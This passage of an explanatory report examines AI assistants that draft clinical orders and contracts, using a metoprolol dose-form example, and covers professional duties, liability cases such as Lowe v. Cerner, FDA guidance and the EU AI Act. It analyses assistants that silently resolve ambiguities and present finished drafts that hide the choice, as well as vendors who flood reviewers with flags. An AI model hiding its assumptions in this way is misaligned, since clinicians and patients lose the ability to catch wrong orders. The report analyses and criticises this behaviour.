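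The block worked far better than ordinary drug alerts, which clinicians override 49% to 96% of the time according to a review cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Clinicians gave up the order 57.2% of the time when the block appeared, compared with 13.5% under the usual procedure. But the hospital's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The block appeared 194 times, so it stopped about 85 more orders than the usual procedure would have, or about 21 for each delayed patient.

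A patient's wait depends on whether anyone can reach the prescriber. For *Reasons and Outcomes of Pharmacy-Initiated Communication with Medical Practices* (Boack, Braesigk et al., 2026), 45 German pharmacies recorded their contacts with doctors' practices for two weeks in November 2023. More than half of the 498 contacts concerned drug shortages and only 4% concerned a wrong or unclear dose, but the reason for a contact made no clear difference to how long it took. Pharmacies needed 1.9 attempts on average. Where they recorded the total time, they settled 70% of cases within an hour, but 13% took more than a day. On a Friday, one pharmacy had a patient who urgently needed to start treatment, but nobody at the practice answered.

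Those few long waits make up most of the total waiting time. If the typical wait is half an hour for cases settled within an hour, 6 hours for those that took up to 12, 18 hours for those that took up to a day and 36 hours for the rest, the average is about six and a half hours, and the slowest 13% of cases account for roughly 70% of the total. A hospital ward should be quicker than an outpatient practice, but the distribution is probably similar, with most answers coming quickly and a few after the doctor's shift has ended. Sending unanswered questions to another doctor after an hour would therefore remove most of the delay.

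### The metoprolol order

Delay matters for the metoprolol patient. Stopping the drug suddenly can worsen chest pain and has caused heart attacks in some people with heart disease, and she is already off it. Too much of it can slow her heart and lower her blood pressure dangerously. The assistant's options compare as follows:

| Option | What the clinician receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
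| Silent resolution | A finished order for the slow-release form | It looks complete, so nobody has a reason to query it |
| Stated assumption | The same order, with a note that it assumes the slow-release form | She signs without reading the note |
| Parallel alternatives | One order with two choices and neither selected | If the software creates two separate orders, both may become active |
| Clarifying question | "Slow-release once a day, or quick-release twice a day?" | She has moved on to the next patient |
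| Abstention | Her other orders, with this one on hold | The patient goes without the drug |
| Keeping the open wording | "Metoprolol 50" | The pharmacist has to call, or guesses |

If the pharmacy record lists only one form as current, the assistant should draft that one and quote the entry it relied on. It should also point out that the chart still lists the old form, because the same confusion will otherwise return at her next visit.

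If both forms are current, the assistant should ask while the clinician is still looking at the screen. Suppose it instead guesses on 100 such orders and is right 90% of the time. If clinicians catch 30% of the errors, as in the earlier cost model, seven patients get an order for the wrong form unless a pharmacist notices. Choosing between two options might take a clinician ten seconds, so asking about all 100 orders would take about 17 minutes. Having a pharmacist ask by phone would take about 15 hours, at the Newfoundland average of 9.1 minutes each.

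The question could look like this:

Suppose an AI assistant drafts six orders, and the one for metoprolol could mean either of two forms that the chart lists as current. One is slow-release, 50 mg by mouth once a day, last dispensed on 4 June. The other is quick-release, 50 mg by mouth twice a day, last dispensed on 11 May. The assistant puts the metoprolol order on hold and asks the clinician to choose one of these or specify another form or dose. The other five orders are ready to sign.

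The screen should not preselect either form, since a tired clinician may accept whatever it already shows. The third choice covers the possibility that she meant 50 mg a day in total, as two quick-release doses of 25 mg. After she chooses, the screen should show the whole order again before she signs, for the same reason that a nurse reads back a finished order.

If the clinician leaves without answering the question, the order should stay on hold, and the nurse and the pharmacist should be able to see that it is waiting and when the patient's next dose would be due. The hospital also has to decide who gets the question if the clinician doesn't reply, and that person needs the authority to prescribe.

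## Professional duty and liability when a draft rests on a hidden choice

The clinician who signs the metoprolol order is responsible for it even if software chose the form, and the lawyer who approves the payment clause is responsible for it too. Neither profession needed new rules for this. Lawyers, doctors, nurses and pharmacists have long worked from other people's incomplete instructions, and their duties already distinguish the gaps they may fill themselves from those they must ask someone about.

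### What a professional may decide alone

American lawyers' duties come from each state's version of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association drafts. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides the objectives of the work, and the lawyer consults the client about how to pursue them. The lawyer may also take steps that the client has impliedly authorized. Under Rule 1.4, the lawyer must explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. A lawyer can therefore choose the order of a contract's clauses without consulting the client. But a client who is the buyer decides whether to pay quarterly or at the end, because that choice changes what the client owes and when.

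The association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and can't do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread the whole set. That shortcut is less safe for ambiguities, because a sample test shows whether the output matches the text, and a clause based on the wrong reading can still match it.

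The opinion also requires lawyers to consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, such as one based on a forecast of a lawsuit's outcome. Rule 1.2 already requires the same consultation for the payment clause. In practice, however, a lawyer can't consult the client about a choice she hasn't noticed.

Firms can address that through supervision. Partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that associates and non-lawyer helpers meet professional standards, and the opinion extends this duty to AI by calling for clear policies and training. A policy could require the assistant to list its assumptions with every draft. Later state guidance, such as the Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705 (2025), takes a similar approach and leaves the lawyer responsible for verifying the tool's output.

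Pharmacists in California work under more specific rules. Under *Section 1761* of the California Code of Regulations, a pharmacist may not dispense a prescription with a significant omission, uncertainty or ambiguity, and must contact the prescriber. *Section 1716* forbids any deviation from a prescription without the prescriber's consent, but makes exceptions for "commonly-accepted pharmaceutical practice" and for substitutions under a separate statute, which lets pharmacists replace a brand with a generic of the same strength and dosage form. A pharmacist can therefore switch the manufacturer of the metoprolol tablets without asking, but can't replace slow-release tablets with quick-release ones.

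California also allows only pharmacists and the interns they supervise to interpret a prescription, under *Section 1793.1*. If a pharmacy used an assistant to turn a doctor's free-text directions into a label, a pharmacist would still have to interpret the directions. The rule doesn't cover an assistant that interprets the same words for the doctor, because no prescription exists yet.

Nurses have a similar duty to question orders. In *Can the registered nurse call in medication ordered by an authorized provider*, the Washington State Board of Nursing holds nurses who carry out an order accountable for clarifying it if they have reason to think it is inaccurate or harmful. According to a legal text from LSU Law, nurses must also judge whether a drug order is reasonable but may not substitute a drug they prefer.

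| Professional | Can decide alone | Has to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | The order of the clauses | When the buyer pays |
| Pharmacist | Which manufacturer's generic to dispense | Which form of metoprolol the prescriber meant |
| Nurse | Which arm to use for an injection | Whether to inject the drug or give it by mouth |

All three professions follow roughly the same rule. A professional may settle a point without asking the client or patient if that person ends up in the same position either way, or if accepted practice settles it. A drafting assistant has no licence and owes none of these duties, but its developer could adopt the same rule.

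### When the signer is negligent

A lawyer who breaks a professional rule can be disciplined, but the violation doesn't automatically entitle the client to damages. The Model Rules state this expressly, though they also state that a violation may be evidence of poor work. To recover money, the client has to prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and that this caused the client a loss.

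Suppose the assistant drafts four quarterly payments and the lawyer approves the clause, but the buyer had always meant to pay once at the end. The lawyer had the term sheet and the delivery schedule, and a competent lawyer who read both would probably see that "30 days after delivery" is ambiguous when there are four deliveries. The assistant's failure to flag the ambiguity is therefore a poor excuse. The lawyer's defence would be stronger if the second reading depended on something she had no reason to know, such as an unusual trade meaning that her client never mentioned.

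The client's loss is harder to prove, because the seller might have refused a single payment anyway. California's Supreme Court held in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that a client who sues a lawyer over a negotiated deal must prove that careful work would have produced a better result. In England, since *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a client who lost a real chance of better terms from a third party can recover a share of what those terms were worth. In the earlier example, a single payment was worth £12,000 to the buyer. If the seller had a 40% chance of agreeing, an English court could award £4,800, while a Californian court would award nothing.

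Few clients would sue over £4,800, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how often silently resolved ambiguities in contracts cause harm. The best-known sanctions for AI drafts, such as those in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), concern invented citations, which are a different problem. Two cases about medical orders are more useful, although neither involved AI.

The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (1962) concerned an order much like "metoprolol 50". A three-month-old girl with heart disease was taking Lanoxin, a form of digitalis, as an oral liquid that her mother gave her. Her cardiologist decided on a slightly larger dose for one day, told the mother, and wrote on the chart, "Give 3.0 cc lanoxin today for 1 dose only". Lanoxin also came as an injection, measured in the same unit but five times as strong. The senior nurse on duty, who knew only of the injection, injected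 3 cc, and the baby died about an hour later.

The dose looked large to the nurse, so before giving it she asked two other doctors on the ward. One thought she was asking about the quantity of the oral medicine and told her that if the cardiologist had written 3 cc, he meant 3 cc. The other thought she meant a single cubic centimetre by injection, so neither realized she was about to inject 3 cc.

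The court held the cardiologist negligent for not specifying the route, since a doctor who leaves an order for others must make his intentions "clear and unmistakable". It held the nurse negligent too, for giving a drug she didn't know and for not calling the doctor who wrote the order. Each was liable for the whole loss. The court rejected the argument by the cardiologist's insurer that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake by a nurse.

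The nurse did ask, but her question failed because it repeated the order without saying how she interpreted it. The first doctor testified that he would have stopped her if she had said "I'm going to inject 3 cc". She also resembles a model that can reach only one reading, because she sensed that something was wrong but had no other form of the drug to suggest.

An assistant that fills the gap changes who is at fault. In *Norton* the cardiologist and the nurse shared liability because the order was visibly incomplete. If the clinician signs "slow-release metoprolol, 50 mg once a day", the pharmacist receives a clear, ordinary prescription. Unless the pharmacy's records point to the other form, dispensing it is probably not negligent. Most of the responsibility then falls on the clinician, who signed an order she didn't intend.

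The Louisiana court judged the cardiologist by the ordinary test for doctors at the time, the skill and care usual among colleagues in good standing in the same community. He lost partly because his colleagues testified that the better practice was to state the route. A clinician who missed a wrong reading in an AI draft could point to the simulation with patient messages, in which most of the physicians missed the error in each faulty draft. If most conscientious doctors would have missed it, she may have read the draft carefully enough to meet the usual standard.

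The patient's lawyer would reply that a whole trade can be careless. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboat owners who hadn't fitted working radios. Courts have usually given custom more weight in medicine, so the argument might fail. But evidence that the clinician's oversight is common would also hurt the company that sold the assistant, because the company could hardly argue that the oversight was unforeseeable.

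### A start time that changed

In the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), software made a choice that its user didn't notice. A surgeon in Virginia wanted staff to monitor a patient's blood oxygen continuously after an operation, starting immediately. Cerner's ordering software prompted her to choose a frequency and a recurrence, which don't fit continuous monitoring well, and she chose "daily" and "once". Choosing "once" set the start time to 10 o'clock the next morning, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy.

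The ordering screen still showed 4:34 that afternoon, the time she had entered the order. The real start time appeared only on the next screen, in the last of 30 orders. Reading them all meant scrolling across several screens, but she could sign them as a group without doing so, and she did. At about 10:30 the next morning she found the patient unresponsive. He survived with brain damage, and both sides agreed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the damage.

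His grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sought $50 million from Cerner. The trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial. According to Yeary (2020), the court reasoned that Cerner had sold a framework for the hospital to configure, and that a choice made after the sale isn't a defect in the product.

The appeals court disagreed, two to one, and sent the case back for trial. The majority found enough evidence for a jury to identify two design defects: a default start time that differed from the one on the ordering screen, and a way to sign orders without seeing them. The hospital had chosen 10 o'clock, but it couldn't change what the ordering screen displayed, which Cerner had fixed in the code. Cerner also had some warning, because a physician at another hospital had complained in 2009 that the software pushed a patient's medicine to the following day. Cerner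 responded by showing the start time in a brighter colour at that hospital.

The majority also corrected the trial court on causation. Under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and everyone whose negligence contributed is liable. The surgeon's oversight would clear Cerner only if Cerner proved that its own conduct had not contributed in the slightest degree. The majority decided only whether a jury could hear the claims. Its opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts.

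The comparison with an AI assistant is close, but it doesn't favour the patient on every point. Cerner's first screen displayed a time that the software wasn't going to use, whereas an assistant that chooses slow-release metoprolol will normally display "slow-release, once a day" in the order the clinician signs. Without a similarly misleading display, a claim against the assistant's vendor would have to rely on the other defect, that the correct information was easy to miss. The claim would be stronger if the assistant had also shown a summary such as "metoprolol restarted as dictated", which would reassure the clinician much as the 4:34 start time reassured the surgeon.

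### Should the vendor pay for a silent default?

The best reason to hold the vendor liable is that it can fix the problem once for everyone. It can make the software prompt the clinician to choose whenever a chart lists two forms, whereas a clinician can only read each order more carefully. The vendor is also the only party that sees how the assistant behaves across hundreds of hospitals, so it may notice a pattern that looks like an isolated slip to each of them. If it is never held liable for a wrong default, it has less reason to look for such patterns.

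Judge Wilkinson, who dissented in *Lowe*, thought Cerner was in the case because it had money. The surgeon had missed a start time shown on the screen, as Boranian (2022) also notes. The hospital's staff had ignored a second order for the same monitoring, from the anaesthetist, and had not checked the patient's vital signs for five and a half hours. The hospital had used the software for six years "without mishap". On this view, professionals are there to catch such errors, and making a supplier pay for their mistakes turns it into an insurer.

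The six years without reported problems are weaker evidence than they seem. Silent defaults draw few complaints because users who never learn there was a choice don't know to complain about it. Most delayed orders also do no lasting harm. The 2009 complaint shows that the problem had already occurred at another hospital, in a case where the record mentioned no injury.

Wilkinson also worried that fear of lawsuits keeps useful products off the market. Vendors of drafting assistants are more likely to respond to that fear by having their products flag a very large number of ambiguities. This would make the vendor safer in court but each flag less useful to the reviewer.

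Product liability claims also face a legal obstacle in the United States, because they require a product. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most American decisions up to then suggested that computerized information wasn't one, although *Lowe* left the matter open. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive settles the point by treating software, including AI, as a product, for anything placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

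Neither system gives the buyer in the supply contract much help, because product liability generally covers injury and property damage, and a badly timed payment is a purely financial loss. The law firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and software vendors commonly limit their liability in those contracts. A patient harmed by the wrong form of metoprolol could try to sue the vendor, but a client with the wrong payment clause could normally sue only the lawyer. An importer's usual remedy for the official's definition of "new vehicles" is to ask a court to set the rule aside, rather than to claim damages.

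The case for vendor liability is strongest when the display hid or misstated the choice and the customer couldn't change the display. It is weak when the draft was a short order that plainly stated the interpretation it used, or when the hospital had switched off a question that the vendor had switched on. Most disputes would probably fall between these cases, and *Lowe* suggests that a jury could then divide responsibility among several defendants.

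### What a flag does to the case

A flag gives the reviewing clinician notice. Without one, she can argue that a careful colleague might also have missed the wrong form. If a flag showed her that the chart listed two forms and she clicked past it, she mostly loses that argument, and the software may have recorded the click.

The same flag helps the vendor, which can argue that it warned her directly. In *Lowe*, the majority treated the surgeon as a user in her own right, although the hospital had bought the software, so a sentence about default dose forms in the hospital's manual might not protect the vendor if the clinician never saw it. Cerner could still argue at trial that a sophisticated hospital knew the risk and should have protected its own staff, but would have to prove it.

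| What happened | Claim against the clinician | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant chose the form without comment | She signed an order she didn't intend | The design hid a choice that mattered |
| She dismissed one clear flag beside the order | Stronger, because she had notice | Weaker, because it warned her |
| She missed a flag among fifty others | Depends on whether anyone could have read them all | Stronger, because the display buried the warning |
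| She answered a direct question wrongly | Strong, because the choice was hers | Weak, unless the question was misleading |
| The hospital had switched the flags off | Weaker, and the hospital shares the blame | Weaker, if it had explained the risk |

These are predictions, and the third row is the least certain. If a firm allows 20 minutes to review the contract with 52 flags from the earlier example, the lawyer has 23 seconds for each flag, even if she reads nothing else. When she misses one, the vendor will say that it flagged the choice, the firm will blame her, and she will reasonably say that she had too little time. The partners who set the 20-minute limit have a duty to supervise her, and an opponent could use the limit as evidence that they didn't take that duty seriously.

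*Lowe* offers some support for the view that an unreadable warning counts for little. The majority sent the case to trial even though the correct start time was on the list. But it also held that the list's layout alone could support only a claim of bad design, not a failure-to-warn claim. A reviewer overwhelmed by flags would therefore do better to challenge the design of the display than to claim that nobody warned her.

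Vendors don't spend their own time reading the flags their assistants raise. If each flag reduces a vendor's legal exposure even a little, the vendor gains by raising them all, including those that aren't worth the reviewer's time. Courts could counter this incentive by asking whether the assistant ranked its flags sensibly, as well as whether a flag existed.

Law firms may be tempted in the opposite direction, to avoid flags altogether, because a dismissed flag can become an exhibit. But recording why the lawyer dismissed a flag protects a firm better than using an assistant that never raises any. Without flags, the ambiguity would still be in the term sheet for any competent lawyer to find, and the firm would have lost a way of finding it. A note such as "Client confirmed one payment at the end, by phone, 3 May" takes a few seconds to type and makes the record evidence of care.

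### What regulators ask of the tool

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains. Two of them affect silent choices. The software must support a professional's judgment without issuing a specific directive, and it must let her independently review the basis of each recommendation so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

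For that independent review, the agency recommends showing relevant patient facts along with "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing or unexpected data. A chart that lists two current forms of the same drug seems to be such an unknown. The agency also advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first to avoid information overload, which is close to recommending ranked flags. It warns about both forms of automation bias.

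Time pressure counts against the exemption, because a hurried clinician has no time for independent review. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language on urgent decisions from one condition but added the issue to the condition on independent review. An assistant for emergency orders will therefore probably still count as a device.

The agency also intends not to act against software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. An assistant that presents one finished order when both forms of metoprolol are plausible doesn't fit that description well. Its vendor would answer that the assistant recommends nothing and only records the clinician's decision. That argument is convincing for "metoprolol, slow-release, 50 once a day" but much less so for "metoprolol 50",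 where the assistant chose the form.

None of this requires a vendor to reveal its assumptions, because the conditions only determine which software is not regulated as a device. Meeting a government standard may not protect the vendor from a lawsuit. Cerner's software had a federal certificate for safety-enhanced design, but the majority in *Lowe* let the claim proceed because Virginia law also recognizes industry standards and the reasonable expectations of users.

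The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The article applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out much of the drafting discussed so far. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges interpret and apply the law, but not AI that helps a private lawyer write a contract or an official write a regulation. Clinical software can also count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that medical devices stayed in the high-risk regime after this year's negotiations over simplifying the Act. However, an AI scribe that only writes up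 consultations may not be a medical device.

The duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software can also be high-risk as a "safety component", but the regulation narrowed that term to exclude AI meant only for convenience or user assistance, which is how a vendor might describe an order-drafting tool.

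Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't specifically require an assistant to show a second reading. A vendor could argue that a training session and a standing notice about over-reliance are enough to keep clinicians aware. But a clinician who knows about automation bias still can't tell from a finished metoprolol order that the chart listed two forms. The duty to help her interpret the output correctly is a better basis for requiring the assistant to tell her, but nobody can rely on that duty for a medical device before August 2028. Until then, a European hospital that wants its assistant to show the choice should put the requirement in the purchase contract.
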